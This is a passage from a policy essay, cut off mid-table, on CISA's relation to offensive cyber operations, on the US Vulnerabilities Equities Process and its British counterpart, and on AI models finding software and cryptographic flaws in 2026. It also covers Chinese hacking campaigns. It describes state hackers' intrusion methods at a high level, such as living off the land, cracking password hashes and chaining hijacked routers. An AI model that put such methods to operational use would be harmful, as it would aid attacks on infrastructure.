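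CISA's parent department therefore now helps to direct hacking operations. The department's criminal investigators, such as those in the Secret Service, are a more natural choice for this work than CISA. But the same Secretary oversees both and can delegate further duties to CISA's director.

CISA published a strategy on 26 October to carry out the White House's policies. *CISA 2030 Sets Out ‘Aggressive, Anticipatory’ Cyber Defense Strategy* (Coker, 2026) reported that the agency promised to move away from "passive defense". The strategy's language is more aggressive than its objectives. *CISA publishes strategy with eye on the next four years* (Starks, 2026) listed objectives that include protecting industrial equipment, advising on software security, analysing infrastructure data and running exercises. CISA's acting director, Nick Andersen, wrote of evicting adversaries "decisively", but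 he meant from American networks.

CISA's language is still moving closer to that of neighbouring agencies. In *CISA outlines internal plan to swiftly address cyber, infrastructure threats*, DiMolfetta (2026) noted that guidance for CISA's staff in November used terms familiar from military and intelligence planning. Later that month, in *Intelligence chief Jay Clayton to lead White House cyber office*, DiMolfetta (2026) reported that the country's intelligence chief would also run the White House's cyber office until the Senate confirmed a permanent director. That office coordinates national cyber policy, including CISA's part in it, so for now the same person is responsible for both intelligence and the White House's work on cyber defence.

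### Proposals to bring CISA closer to offence

At a House hearing in January 2026 called "Defense through Offense", speakers disagreed about what more offence would mean for CISA. Cilluffo (2026), in *Testimony of Frank Cilluffo*, supported a more assertive approach abroad while CISA protected networks at home. Under this arrangement, CISA would stay out of the attacks but have to deal with any retaliation. Thompson (2026), in *Subcommittee Hearing Statement of Ranking Member Bennie G. Thompson (D-MS)*, objected that Congress should find out why CISA had lost so many staff before considering operations that might provoke a response.

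That objection is stronger if offence achieves only temporary results. According to a commentary in Lawfare, the administration fully supported the strategy's offensive pillar but was half-hearted about the rest. The commentary described even very effective operations as only slowing adversaries down. The US government had dismantled the network of hijacked machines used by Volt Typhoon, a Chinese hacking group, without stopping the group for good.

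Drew Bagley of CrowdStrike, a large cybersecurity company, wanted CISA to be more directly involved in action against hackers. He proposed that it consult industry, probably through its Joint Cyber Defense Collaborative, to draw up a "Most Wanted" list of criminal groups. CISA would then collect "targeting information" about them and organise action by law enforcement or, where appropriate, the intelligence agencies. He wanted similar coordination against hackers working for foreign states, with more military and intelligence action.

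Bagley's plan would not require CISA to break into anything, and he believed that the law behind the collaborative already gave the agency the powers it needed. If he is right, CISA could start coordinating offensive operations without a vote in Congress or any change to its place in government.

The case for the plan is respectable, because taking down a ransomware gang's servers protects hospitals, and CISA knows many of the companies that could help. *New FBI cyber strategy promises increase in adversary disruptions* (Geller, 2026) reports that the FBI already does this kind of work and promised more of it in September. But an AI developer that joined the collaborative to learn how to protect its models might end up helping to select targets. Before sharing anything sensitive, developers and safety researchers should ask CISA to agree in writing not to use their information to select targets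 without their consent.

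## The Vulnerabilities Equities Process: how much the defensive side decides

When the US government finds a flaw in widely used software, its defenders want to tell the maker, while its hackers may want to keep the flaw secret and use it. The conflict is sharpest over zero-days, flaws the maker doesn't know about and so hasn't fixed.

The government settles these conflicts through the Vulnerabilities Equities Process (VEP). "Equities" are different agencies' interests in a flaw. An agency can't both disclose a flaw and keep it secret, so the VEP is a more direct test of the defensive side's influence than any jointly written guidance.

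The government began the process in secret in 2010. *On VEP* recounts that the public first heard of it in 2014, through a White House blog post about Heartbleed, a serious flaw in encryption software. More details came out after the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, sued for them. In November 2017 the White House published a 14-page charter, after what Henderson (2017), in *Post-WannaCry, White House Clarifies Approach to Vulnerability Disclosure*, described as months of review. Rob Joyce, the President's cybersecurity coordinator and a former head of the NSA's hacking unit, presented it.

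### From discovery to decision

Suppose an NSA analyst finds a flaw in a router that American hospitals and a foreign ministry both use. The charter requires a review if a flaw is newly discovered and not publicly known. It treats a flaw as publicly known once the maker knows about it, even if nobody else does. The router's maker has no idea, so the flaw goes through these steps:

1. The NSA submits it to the secretariat that runs the process, with a recommendation to disclose it or keep it.
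2. Within one business day, the secretariat notifies the other agencies that take part.
3. Any agency with an interest in the flaw has five business days to say whether it agrees.
4. If agencies disagree, their specialists have seven business days to look for a compromise.
5. If they don't find one, the case goes to the Equities Review Board, which meets monthly. The board tries to reach a consensus and otherwise decides by majority vote.
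6. An agency that disputes the result can contest it, which sends the case up through the National Security Council system.

If the board decides to disclose the flaw, the NSA would normally tell the maker, within seven business days if possible. If the board decides to keep the flaw secret, it reconsiders that decision every year until someone discloses or repairs the flaw. The board can also choose an option in between, such as telling hospitals how to protect their routers without revealing the flaw, or restricting how the NSA uses it.

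The charter lists four groups of criteria. The defensive ones include how widely people use the affected product, how much harm an attacker could do, how likely others are to find the flaw, and whether users would install a fix. The operational ones include how useful the flaw is for spying, military operations or criminal investigations, and whether the agency has another way to get the same result. The other two groups cover the government's relations with companies and with foreign partners.

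Under the charter, the default is disclosure unless an agency shows a "demonstrable, overriding interest" in using the flaw. But the charter doesn't weight its criteria, so two boards could follow it faithfully and reach opposite decisions about the router.

### Who has a vote

Ten bodies sit on the board: the departments of Defense, Homeland Security, Justice, State, the Treasury, Energy and Commerce, plus the CIA, the Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI) and the White House budget office. The Defense Department's seat covers the NSA and US Cyber Command. Homeland Security's seat covers the Secret Service, which may want to use flaws in its criminal investigations, and the operations centre that later became part of CISA.

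CISA can therefore take part in the process but has no vote of its own. *It's Time to Reform the U.S. Vulnerabilities Equities Process* predicted that Jen Easterly, then CISA's director, would take part in reviews "in some manner", and the public record gives little more detail. CISA can urge its parent department to vote for disclosure and to contest a decision to keep a flaw secret, but it can't veto that decision.

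Intelligence and military bodies don't have an automatic majority. The Treasury, Energy and Commerce departments look after industries that would suffer if someone else used the flaw, and the State Department has to deal with angry allies. The defensive side could win a vote if those departments had staff who understood the flaw well enough to argue with the NSA.

The NSA also serves as the secretariat. This gives it no extra vote, but it handles the paperwork and records and learns of every flaw that another agency submits. The charter put the President's cybersecurity coordinator, or an equivalent successor, in charge of the process. The White House abolished that post in 2018, and public documents don't make clear who holds the role now. It may have passed to the head of the White House cyber office, who is currently also the country's intelligence chief.

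The charter exempts a flaw from the vote if the government obtained it under an agreement with a company or foreign partner to restrict disclosure, or if it involves some sensitive operations. The details are in a classified annex. An agency records these flaws itself and reports them to the board's chair, while the other members learn only how many there are.

In 2016, the FBI paid an outside group to open an iPhone that had belonged to one of the attackers in the San Bernardino shooting. The FBI then said it couldn't submit the flaw to the Vulnerabilities Equities Process because it hadn't bought the technical details. There is a reasonable argument for letting agencies buy flaws on such terms, because sellers may refuse to deal with a customer who discloses what they sell. But defensive agencies have less say as the government buys more flaws this way.

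### What the numbers leave out

In 2015 the NSA said it had disclosed more than 91% of the flaws it had reviewed internally in products made or used in the United States. Makers had already fixed some of the rest, and the NSA had kept others secret for national security reasons.

This high percentage gives a trivial flaw the same weight as a critical one. The NSA also didn't say how long it had waited before telling the makers. Reuters reported at the time, citing former officials, that the agency often used flaws in its own operations before disclosing them. An agency could therefore disclose every flaw it found after using each one for years.

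When Zero Day's *U.S. Government Disclosed 39 Zero-Day Vulnerabilities in 2023, Per First-Ever Report* appeared, ODNI had published an annual figure only for the 2023 fiscal year. ODNI's *FY23 VEP Annual Report Unclassified Appendix* reports that the government disclosed 39 flaws, of which 29 were new submissions and 10 came from earlier years. Those 10 are mildly encouraging, because they suggest that reconsidering old cases sometimes changes the outcome. But the makers of those products waited at least until the next fiscal year to hear about a flaw that the government already knew about.

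ODNI didn't publish how many flaws the government kept, so the disclosure rate is unknown. The 39 disclosures would be 91% of 43 reviewed flaws, but only 10% of 390. A classified report to Congress includes the number of flaws submitted and the number excluded from review. The law also requires ODNI to publish how many of the disclosed flaws vendors repaired. ODNI stated that the intelligence agencies don't collect this information, so some of the 39 flaws may not have been repaired.

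The NSA does sometimes disclose valuable vulnerabilities. *A role for the vulnerabilities equities process in securing software supply chains* (Loomis and Scott, 2021) describes a flaw in Windows 10 that the agency reported to Microsoft and then announced publicly in January 2020. Many intelligence services would have liked to keep the flaw secret, because an attacker could have used it to read encrypted web traffic or to pass off malicious programs as legitimate ones.

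### EternalBlue

The NSA's best-known decision to keep a flaw secret ended badly. Its hackers found a weakness in the way Windows computers share files over a network, and built a tool called EternalBlue that could take over a machine without its user clicking on anything. Former employees later told the *Washington Post* that the agency had used the tool for more than five years. They said it had produced an extraordinary amount of intelligence, and that staff had debated whether the flaw was too dangerous to keep secret. No public record shows whether the VEP's board ever considered the flaw.

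In August 2016 a group calling itself the Shadow Brokers began publishing stolen NSA tools. The NSA eventually warned Microsoft about the flaw that one of them, EternalBlue, exploited, and Microsoft released a patch on 14 March 2017. A month later the Shadow Brokers published EternalBlue. On 12 May North Korean hackers released WannaCry, a program that used EternalBlue to spread between machines, encrypted victims' files and demanded payment. It reached more than 200,000 computers in about 150 countries and disrupted roughly a third of England's hospital trusts, which cancelled thousands of appointments. In June Russian military hackers used the same tool in the NotPetya attack, which caused an estimated $10 billion in damage.

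Microsoft had released a patch two months before WannaCry, and the victims hadn't installed it, as the NSA's defenders can fairly point out. Earlier disclosure wouldn't have saved an organisation that never updates its computers, but it would have given everyone else years instead of weeks to install the patch, and by 2017 many of the oldest machines would have gone out of use.

The leak also put pressure on the White House to explain itself. Dark Reading's *White House Releases New Charter for Using, Disclosing Security Vulnerabilities* (2017) presented the charter as a response to demands for openness that grew after the Shadow Brokers appeared. The Washington Times (2017) also linked it to the loss of classified tools that attackers then used widely. Under the charter, the board considers how likely others are to discover a flaw or learn of it. In principle this includes learning of it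 through theft, but agencies must then judge how well they keep their own secrets.

### The British process

Charlet, Romanosky and Thompson (2017), in *It’s Time for the International Community to Get Serious About Vulnerability Equities*, praised the American charter as a break with blanket secrecy. A year later GCHQ published an account of its own process, which also starts from the position that disclosure is in the national interest.

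A panel of technical experts from the British intelligence agencies, including the NCSC, considers each flaw first. If they can't agree, the case goes to an equity board that includes members from other parts of government and is usually chaired by someone from the NCSC. The NCSC's chief executive chairs a committee that oversees the process, and can send an exceptional case to GCHQ's director and the Foreign Secretary. At least once a year, GCHQ reviews the flaws it has kept secret. The Investigatory Powers Commissioner, a senior judge who supervises official surveillance, checks how the process works.

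| | United States | United Kingdom |
|---|---|---|
| Who runs the paperwork | NSA | GCHQ |
| Who chairs | A White House official | Usually someone from the NCSC |
| The defensive agency's position | CISA has a voice through Homeland Security's seat | The NCSC's chief executive oversees the process |
| Further appeal | National Security Council system | GCHQ's director, then the Foreign Secretary |
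| Outside check | Classified reports to Congress | Investigatory Powers Commissioner |
| Some of the flaws left out | Those under restrictive agreements | Those a partner has already considered and shared |

The NCSC is part of GCHQ, a spy agency, yet it has far more formal control over vulnerability disclosure than CISA does. This complicates the case for preferring CISA because it is separate from intelligence. However, the NCSC's chief executive works for GCHQ's director, so the NCSC's control may be weaker than it looks when GCHQ badly wants to keep a vulnerability secret.

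The NCSC has had at least one impressive result. In 2019 it told Microsoft about BlueKeep, a flaw in older versions of Windows that could have let an attack spread by itself, as WannaCry did. But Britain doesn't publish regular totals for the flaws it keeps, so outsiders can't tell which country's defenders win more often.

### How often other people find the same flaw

Keeping a flaw is easier to justify if nobody else is likely to find it. Two studies from 2017 reached very different estimates.

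Lillian Ablon and Andy Bogart at the research institute RAND studied more than 200 zero-days that a private group had collected between 2002 and 2016. They estimated that outsiders find and disclose about 5.7% of such a collection in a year. The average flaw stayed unknown to the public for almost seven years.

Trey Herr, Bruce Schneier and Christopher Morris estimated that roughly 15 to 20% of flaws are reported independently by a second person within a year. They looked for such repeat reports in public records of more than 4,300 flaws in web browsers, Android phones and encryption software.

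Neither figure is a rediscovery rate for the NSA's own collection. RAND could count only rediscoveries that became public, so it missed any flaw that another intelligence service had found and was secretly using. Herr and colleagues studied products that many people search for flaws at once, often for rewards, which makes duplicate discoveries more common. The rate for an unusual flaw in an obscure router is probably closer to RAND's estimate, and the rate for an obvious flaw in a popular browser is probably closer to Herr and colleagues' estimate.

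The difference becomes much larger over several years. If *p* is the chance that someone rediscovers a flaw in a given year, the chance that nobody does is 1 − *p*. The chance that nobody does for *n* years in a row is (1 − *p*)^*n*, so the chance that at least one person does is:

1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*

With RAND's estimate, the chance over five years is 1 − 0.943^5, or about 25%.

| Yearly chance of rediscovery | Within two years | Within five years |
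|---|---|---|
| 5.7% (RAND) | 11% | 25% |
| 20% (top of the range from Herr and colleagues) | 36% | 67% |
| 50% (hypothetical) | 75% | 97% |

The formula assumes that the chance stays the same every year and for every flaw. In a real collection, people find the easy flaws first, so the ones left are probably harder to find than the average suggests.

Even at the low estimate, the risk adds up for a government that keeps many flaws. If it keeps 50 and each has a 5.7% chance of being found by someone else within a year, there is about a 95% chance that at least one will be found, assuming the discoveries are independent, and the government wouldn't know which one.

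Others can also obtain a flaw without rediscovering it. The Shadow Brokers stole EternalBlue. The security company Symantec reported in 2019 that another hacking group had been using versions of NSA tools a year before the Shadow Brokers published them, perhaps after observing them in an NSA attack. The totals in the table therefore underestimate the whole risk.

### When AI finds flaws in bulk

Both studies describe a time when people found most flaws, slowly and at considerable expense. AI models have changed this. According to a ProPublica investigation that Techdirt republished in August 2026, an internal Microsoft presentation showed that in April alone, Claude Mythos Preview had found 90 "critical" and 141 "important" flaws in SharePoint, a single Microsoft product for sharing documents at work. The total of 231 is almost six times the number of flaws the US government disclosed through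 the VEP in all of fiscal 2023.

This weakens the case for keeping flaws in two ways. First, *p* probably rises, since a rival with a similar model can search the same program and is likely to notice the same mistakes. Thousands of copies of one model don't differ in habits and interests the way human researchers do. The 50% in the table is hypothetical because nobody has good data yet on how often different models find the same flaws. Second, each flaw becomes easier to replace. An agency that can find another way into the foreign ministry by next week loses little by telling the router's maker about this one.

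There are arguments against disclosure. ProPublica reported that Mythos was finding flaws faster than Microsoft could fix them, so another disclosed flaw may just join a long queue. Publishing a fix also shows attackers what was wrong, and AI can help them exploit it before everyone has updated. If software makers eventually clear the queue, the few flaws that remain will be more valuable to spies than flaws are now.

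These points support careful timing of disclosure more than secrecy. A maker can decide which flaws to repair first only if it knows about them, and a long repair queue is no reason to hide the worst ones. An intelligence agency could still argue for keeping a rare flaw secret if today's models consistently miss it, but it would have to check again whenever a better model came out, and a yearly review is too slow for that.

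*After the Flood*, by Jason Healey and Michael Daniel (2026), argues that the United States must change how it keeps flaws for offensive operations because AI is finding so many of them. Daniel's criticism is notable because he oversaw the VEP as President Obama's cybersecurity coordinator and wrote the 2014 blog post that revealed it. The VEP's ten member bodies meet monthly, which gives them time to properly discuss a handful of hard cases but not hundreds.

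### Flaws that AI companies find

The White House wrote the charter for flaws the government knows about. It applies easily when a federal agency uses an AI model to find a zero-day, but less easily when a company does.

| What happens | Does the charter apply? | Who decides whether to disclose? |
|---|---|---|
| An agency finds a zero-day with an AI model | Yes, unless an exception applies | The agencies, through the VEP |
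| An AI company tells the software's maker | No, because the maker knows | The company and the maker |
| An AI company tells only the government | Probably, unless an agreement restricts disclosure | The agencies decide for themselves; the company can still tell the maker |
| An AI company finds a weakness in the mathematics of encryption | Unclear | In December 2026, the companies in consultation with the government |

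AI widens a gap in the second row. Once a maker knows about a flaw, the charter no longer requires a review, even if the repair is months away. An intelligence agency that learns of the flaw in the meantime can use it without asking the board. This matters more now that makers have longer repair queues and the government has set up a clearinghouse, with NSA support, to collect flaws from across industry.

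In a 2020 directive about flaws in federal agencies' own systems, CISA promised researchers that it would not submit to the VEP any flaw it received or helped to coordinate under that directive. A similar promise for flaws in AI systems would give developers a concrete reason to report to CISA rather than to the NSA.

### The December 2026 disclosure

On 5 December 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI announced in a joint statement (Anthropic, 2026) that their researchers had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They had found them while testing unreleased models, and had "promptly" told the US government. The companies said that the weaknesses weren't an immediate threat to the public and didn't affect the new post-quantum standards, which NIST designed to withstand future quantum computers. They named no algorithms and withheld their methods.

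The government had already revealed part of this. On 2 December, the NSA, CISA and the White House cyber office announced that AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting some systems in use. The same day, the NSA separately urged operators of the most sensitive government networks to "immediately accelerate" their move to post-quantum encryption, according to *Feds* (Matishak and Martin, 2026). The agency told them to remove several unapproved methods but didn't say anyone had broken those methods. *NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Advisory* (Tsai, 2026) collected the reactions, including a report that British officials had confirmed the discovery and also saw no immediate threat.

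Many people confused this with work Anthropic had published two days earlier, on 30 November, about possible weaknesses in the mathematics behind two of the post-quantum algorithms. *OpenAI, Anthropic say their nonpublic cryptography research presents no ‘immediate threat’* (Johnson, 2026) separates the two findings and notes that the lack of detail about the secret finding led to increasingly dire speculation. *The world is not ending* (Caputo, Pantazi and Kay, 2026) reports that cryptocurrencies plunged during the week and that an official felt the need to say people didn't have to hoard food.

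It is debatable whether the charter covers such a discovery. Soghoian (2026), in *Silence at NIST, Panic on X*, thinks it probably doesn't apply to attacks on the mathematics of cryptography. The charter defines a vulnerability as a weakness in an information system or its components, and a theorem isn't obviously either. But the charter was evidently meant to cover some cryptographic flaws, because it has a rule for those in functions that the NSA has certified or approved. The finder must report these flaws to the NSA, which takes responsibility for submitting them.

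The chief executive of Cloudflare, which protects a large share of the world's websites, said that the government or the companies had briefed his firm. If enough makers of encryption software already know about a weakness, an agency could treat it as publicly known and skip the review, even though the public can't tell which algorithm to worry about.

Neither company said whether the VEP played any part. Anthropic described "close consultation on what to disclose and when". The VEP's charter binds federal agencies and gives them no power to silence a company about its own discovery, so the companies apparently cooperated by choice. They had political reasons to do so, as the government's main spokesman on 5 December, Director of National Intelligence Jay Clayton, reminded them of the commitments they had made in a White House accord. CISA had signed the joint statement, but the technical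 advice came from the NSA, and NIST, which is responsible for the civilian standards, said little.

The companies had a good case for holding back the details. A software maker can fix an ordinary flaw and send out an update, but replacing a widely used encryption method takes years because so many products have to change. Adversaries are also storing encrypted messages in the hope of reading them later. Anthropic was more open when less was at stake. Its *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses* (July 2026) describes attacks that Claude Mythos Preview found on a proposed signature scheme and on a weakened version of a standard cipher. Neither attack affected any system in use.

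Secrecy also has drawbacks, and outsiders can't judge whether the government has weighed them properly against the benefits. Engineers who don't know which method is weak can't decide what to replace first. Soghoian warns that a rushed migration could take important systems down. He also asks whether the NSA already knew about the weaknesses and kept them secret so it could read other people's messages. No public evidence shows that it did. The agency's public call to migrate suggests that defensive concerns at least partly prevailed this time, since an agency that cared only about reading messages would have preferred to stay silent. But it directed the call mainly at the government's own most sensitive networks, and it could protect those while still exploiting everyone else's.

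### Proposals for reform

The VEP is still mostly an executive policy, which a president can rewrite without Congress. The PATCH Act, a bipartisan 2017 bill, would have put the board into law and made the Secretary of Homeland Security its chair, but it never passed. The bill would have done more for the defensive side than anything in the charter, although the Secretary now also oversees officials who help direct hacking operations.

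*To Patch or Not to Patch* (Kenway and Garcia, 2021) criticized the process for lacking accountability, transparency and public trust. An essay in War Room, the US Army War College's online journal, says other critics want the process to add private-sector members, set common standards for assessing flaws, and reconsider withheld flaws sooner. Earlier reviews look more urgent now that a new AI model can invalidate last year's estimate of how likely others are to find the same flaw. Adding private-sector members would be harder, because a software company on the board would learn about flaws in its competitors' products.

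Healey and Daniel called for change in September 2026, and Soghoian did in December. Soghoian wants people from outside the intelligence and national security agencies to take part in any decision to keep a weakness this serious secret. Giving CISA a vote would fit that idea reasonably well. The vote would help more if the government also had to bring AI companies' discoveries, including those in mathematics, to the board and publish how many flaws it keeps secret each year.

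## China as the named threat, and whether it pushes civilian defence towards a race

Two Chinese hacking campaigns, Volt Typhoon and Salt Typhoon, have shaped much of CISA's work since 2023. Safety advocates might worry that a partner so concerned with China will add to race pressure, which is the pressure on a country or company to build more capable AI faster because a rival might. Whether it does depends largely on what officials ask for when they name China as a threat.

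### Volt Typhoon

Volt Typhoon breaks into the networks of American power, water, transport and communications companies and then does very little. CISA, the NSA and the FBI first warned about the group in May 2023. Their fuller account in February 2024, CISA's *PRC State-Sponsored Actors Compromise and Maintain Persistent Access to U.S. Critical Infrastructure*, concluded with high confidence that the hackers were preparing to disrupt physical equipment in a crisis or war. Microsoft had reached a similar conclusion in 2023, but with only medium confidence, according to *Major Cyber Incident* (Bamber and Shelley, 2026).

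The hackers usually get in through a flaw in a router or firewall and look for an administrator's password. They use it to reach the server that manages the organisation's accounts, and copy the file of users' scrambled passwords to crack on their own machines. They then log in as real employees and use tools that come with Windows, a technique called "living off the land", so security software that looks for malicious programs finds none. The group kept its access to some victims for at least five years. In one case it reached a system that controls physical equipment and could have moved on to a second.

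The agencies inferred the group's purpose from its choice of victims and its habit of stealing fresh passwords while doing little else. Newer evidence complicates that inference. In October 2026 Black Lotus Labs, the research arm of the telecoms company Lumen, described a method it calls Silent Train. The group links hijacked routers and other devices into a chain that hides the hackers' location, uses it for about four hours on average, and then discards it. *Researchers uncover Volt Typhoon's covert, ephemeral network* (Kapko, 2026) reports that the hackers can build a new chain in under two minutes. The lab has notified hundreds of victims. *China's 'Volt Typhoon' quietly built another hacking network following US crackdown* (DiMolfetta, 2026) cites sources who say Energy Department facilities were also affected.

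Many of the victims are in Hawaii, California and Texas, which have major military bases. This supports the theory that the hackers are preparing for a conflict over Taiwan. But in *Silent Train* (Zetter, 2026), the lead researcher says the hackers also took documents about military operations, and that he thinks they were both spying and preparing for conflict. The chairman of a House committee therefore seems to have been too confident when he told a hearing in January 2024 that the intrusions' "sole purpose" was to be ready to destroy American infrastructure.

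### Salt Typhoon

Salt Typhoon spies on people through their phone companies. In NSA's *Countering Chinese State-Sponsored Actors Compromise of Networks Worldwide* (2025), agencies from 13 countries traced the activity to at least 2021 and linked it to three Chinese companies that supply the country's military and intelligence services. The hackers take over the large routers that carry a phone company's traffic, change the settings so they can return, and copy data as it passes. They also use trusted connections between companies to enter other networks.

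The hackers used flaws that the makers already knew about, including one from 2018 in Cisco equipment. The agencies had not seen the hackers use any zero-days.

The public learned of the campaign in 2024. The hackers had breached at least nine American telecoms and internet companies and targeted the phones of politicians, including Donald Trump. They also reached the systems that phone companies use for court-ordered wiretaps. By August 2025 the FBI was warning that the campaign had targeted more than 200 American companies and extended to 80 countries, according to SiliconANGLE's *FBI and allies warn Salt Typhoon cyber campaign* (2025).

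In August 2026, a House committee also claimed that three Chinese state-owned phone companies had kept equipment and network links in the United States after regulators denied or revoked their licences (Constantin, 2026, *Chinese carriers never left US networks, House report says*). The network of one, China Mobile International, appeared at least 192 times in routes to the hackers' servers. The committee acknowledged that this evidence wasn't definitive, and it didn't accuse the company's American staff of taking part.

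China denies responsibility for both campaigns. In 2024 Chinese state agencies called Volt Typhoon an American invention and blamed a criminal ransomware gang for the intrusions. *US Congress ‘Salt Typhoon’ report politicizes cybersecurity, lacks technical evidence* (Chen, 2026), published in the state-run Global Times, quotes Chinese experts who dismissed the House report as political. However, the *Wall Street Journal* reported in April 2025 that Chinese officials had made remarks at a private meeting in Geneva that the Americans present took as an indirect admission. The agreement of 13 governments on Salt Typhoon is also fairly strong evidence of Chinese responsibility, though their conclusions weren't all independent because many of them share intelligence.

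### Hunting for intruders and encrypting messages

CISA's director, Jen Easterly, testified at a House hearing on 31 January 2024 about the agency's response to Volt Typhoon. Her written testimony, *The CCP Cyber Threat to the American Homeland and National Security* (Easterly, 2024), listed three kinds of work: finding and evicting intruders, helping whole industries protect themselves, and preparing essential services to keep running during an attack. Installing updates couldn't remove hackers who were already inside and using real passwords, so CISA's staff had to search victims' networks for them. They found and removed Chinese hackers from aviation, water, energy and transport organisations. CISA was also continuously monitoring the networks of nearly 30 infrastructure operators that had volunteered.

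Hunting for intruders is slow, and companies do much of it themselves. In 2024 T-Mobile's security staff searched for months for signs of Salt Typhoon. When they found a compromised machine in a data centre near Seattle, the company's security chief and three colleagues went there and cut the cable, according to SC Media's *T-Mobile cybersecurity staff cut cable to expel Chinese hackers* (2026).

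In response to Salt Typhoon, CISA told senior officials and politicians in December 2024 to use only messaging apps with end-to-end encryption, which prevents anyone except the sender and recipient from reading a message. Foreign spies had reached the systems that phone companies built to comply with a 1994 law requiring them to make wiretapping possible. CISA's advice made private conversations harder for any government to read, including the US government. The FBI had complained for years that such apps hampered its investigations.

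The government has also tried to take away the hijacked devices that Chinese hackers hide behind. On the morning of the 2024 hearing, the FBI announced that it had removed Volt Typhoon's software from hundreds of American routers under a court order. Volt Typhoon then relied more heavily on Silent Train. Agencies from ten countries published a joint report on networks of hijacked devices in April 2026. The Washington Times (2026) noted that many of the devices were so old that their makers no longer issued security updates. *Federal authorities disrupt China-backed hacking operation targeting US critical infrastructure* (Jones, 2026) reported that in August the government disrupted another Chinese operation that had used hijacked devices for years. These disruptions delay the hackers, but authorities will have to keep repeating them until someone replaces the old routers.

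### Looking for faults at home

From 2022 until January 2025, the United States had a Cyber Safety Review Board that investigated major hacks roughly as accident investigators study plane crashes. The Department of Homeland Security set it up with members from government and private companies, and CISA supported its work. The board couldn't fine anyone or force companies to give evidence.

Its best-known report, from 2024, concerned a Chinese intrusion into Microsoft's email service the year before. The hackers read the messages of more than 500 people at 22 organisations, including the Commerce Secretary and the American ambassador to China. They forged logins with a digital key that Microsoft created in 2016 and should have retired years earlier. Microsoft couldn't determine how they got the key.

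The board accepted that China was responsible but directed most of its criticism at Microsoft. It concluded that the company could have prevented the intrusion and had an inadequate security culture. The State Department had discovered the hackers only because it paid extra for detailed logs, which many other customers lacked. After talks with CISA, Microsoft had already agreed to give customers more logs at no charge. The report is good evidence that officials can name China as the attacker and still concentrate on repairing American systems.

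The board began an inquiry into Salt Typhoon in late 2024. On 20 January 2025, the first day of President Trump's second term, the department dismissed all members of its advisory committees, which ended the inquiry. The department's acting head cited a commitment to "eliminating the misuse of resources", according to Cybersecurity Dive. Gizmodo noted that departing members could reapply. Seven months later, the 13 countries' agencies wrote that they still lacked critical information about how the hackers had first got into their victims' networks. A completed inquiry might have supplied some of it.

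CISA also withheld a study of weaknesses in American phone networks from the public for four years, despite pressure from Congress. Gallagher (2026), in *US Was Warned of Telecoms Risk Years Before Salt Typhoon Hack*, reported that the study, which CISA commissioned in 2022, had found "major structural vulnerabilities". Senator Ron Wyden believes earlier publication would have given Congress time to require security standards and prevent the Salt Typhoon hacks.

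Wyden may be too optimistic. The study identified weaknesses in SS7, an old system that phone companies use to connect calls between their networks. Two former officials told Gallagher that the hackers hadn't used SS7 to break in, though one said the hackers had used it to scout targets. Congress might also have done nothing. In January 2025 the Federal Communications Commission ruled that phone companies had a legal duty to secure their networks, but it withdrew the ruling in November under a new chairman. Still, Wyden is right that lawmakers can't easily demand repairs to weaknesses that an agency keeps secret.

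### Repair, retaliation and faster AI

An official who names China as a threat can ask their own country to do at least three things: repair its systems, retaliate against the hackers, or build stronger AI sooner. Only the last is strictly race pressure, though retaliation can make a race more likely by increasing hostility. Most of the 2024 statements below come from the House Select Committee on the CCP's transcript of the hearing (2024).

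| Who | What they wanted | Response |
|---|---|---|
| Jen Easterly, CISA, 2024 | Legal liability for makers of insecure software | Repair |
| Jen Easterly, CISA, 2024 | A credible threat of punishment, alongside better defences | Retaliation and repair |
| Harry Coker, White House, 2024 | More responsibility for the organisations best able to defend themselves | Repair |
| Raja Krishnamoorthi, House, 2024 | A search for hidden malware, and a decisive response if China activates it | Repair and retaliation |
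| Mike Waltz, incoming White House adviser, December 2024 | Going on the offensive and imposing higher costs on hackers | Retaliation |
| Ron Wyden, Senate, 2026 | Compulsory security standards for phone companies | Repair |
| A commission that advises Congress on China, November 2024 | A programme like the Manhattan Project to build AI that matches or surpasses people | Faster AI |
| White House, 2026 | Winning the AI race | Faster AI |

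Easterly told the committee that Chinese hackers had exploited "very basic flaws in our technology" and that the United States had "made it easy on them". She was arguing for Secure by Design and presented China as the reason it was urgent.

Other statements are harder to classify. General Paul Nakasone, who led both the NSA and US Cyber Command, said that imposing costs on China included publishing what its hackers were doing. The FBI's cleanup of American routers both repaired them and took a tool away from China. The FBI's director wanted Congress to protect the bureau's budget because China's hackers outnumbered the bureau's cyber staff by at least 50 to one. That is a kind of race, but not one to build AI. Coker described the White House's cybersecurity strategy as "threat-agnostic", so at least on paper it didn't depend on China.

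None of the four witnesses asked for more capable AI in their opening statements. The calls to build it faster came from people mainly concerned with economic and military power. This is a small selection of statements, and the hearing took place before AI models could hack as well as they do now, but it suggests that someone can take Volt Typhoon very seriously without wanting an AI race.

CISA can still add to race pressure indirectly, because politicians who want faster AI development can cite its warnings. It can't control how they use the warnings, but it can choose how much to say about China. The four most urgent steps in its 2024 advisory on Volt Typhoon were to install updates, use logins that resist phishing, keep logs, and plan to replace old equipment. These steps would help against a hacker from any country, and some would help against a misaligned AI agent.

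But removing China from every warning would be a mistake. People hunting for intruders need to know how a particular group behaves, and a water company may ignore a warning about unspecified criminals. It would be more sensible to name China where doing so helps someone find or stop its hackers, and to leave it out of general advice on AI.

### Giving defenders the best models first

A race can also start, less obviously, from a reasonable wish to protect people. If a new model can find flaws nobody else has found, defenders should be able to use it before attackers can. Someone can then argue that the United States must always build the most capable model first. Describing leaked documents about Chinese attack exercises, Breached.company quotes a researcher who gave the extreme version of this argument: "Whoever possesses the better AI wins."

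The case for early access is strong. When a company releases a model to everyone at once, a criminal can start looking for flaws in a hospital's software on the same day as the supplier. If the supplier gets the model three months earlier, it can repair many of the flaws before the criminal sees them. Speed also matters after a repair. Constantin (2026) reported in *A Chinese state-linked botnet has grown to 1,500 hacked routers* that a network of 1,500 hijacked routers linked to Volt Typhoon searches for vulnerable equipment within hours of a new flaw becoming public.

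But defenders can get a head start without anyone building models faster. Call the time between giving defenders the model and releasing it to everyone *D*, and the time until a rival has an equally good model *L*. Attackers can use whichever arrives first, so the defenders' head start is:

*H* = min(*D*, *L*)

Suppose a developer waits three months before releasing its model and a Chinese competitor needs six months (*L*) to match it. The head start is three months. Finishing the model three months earlier would have raised *L* to nine months but left the head start at three. Waiting six months before the release would double the head start to six months.

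| What the developer does | *D* | *L* | Head start |
|---|---|---|---|
| Releases the model to everyone at once | 0 months | 6 months | None |
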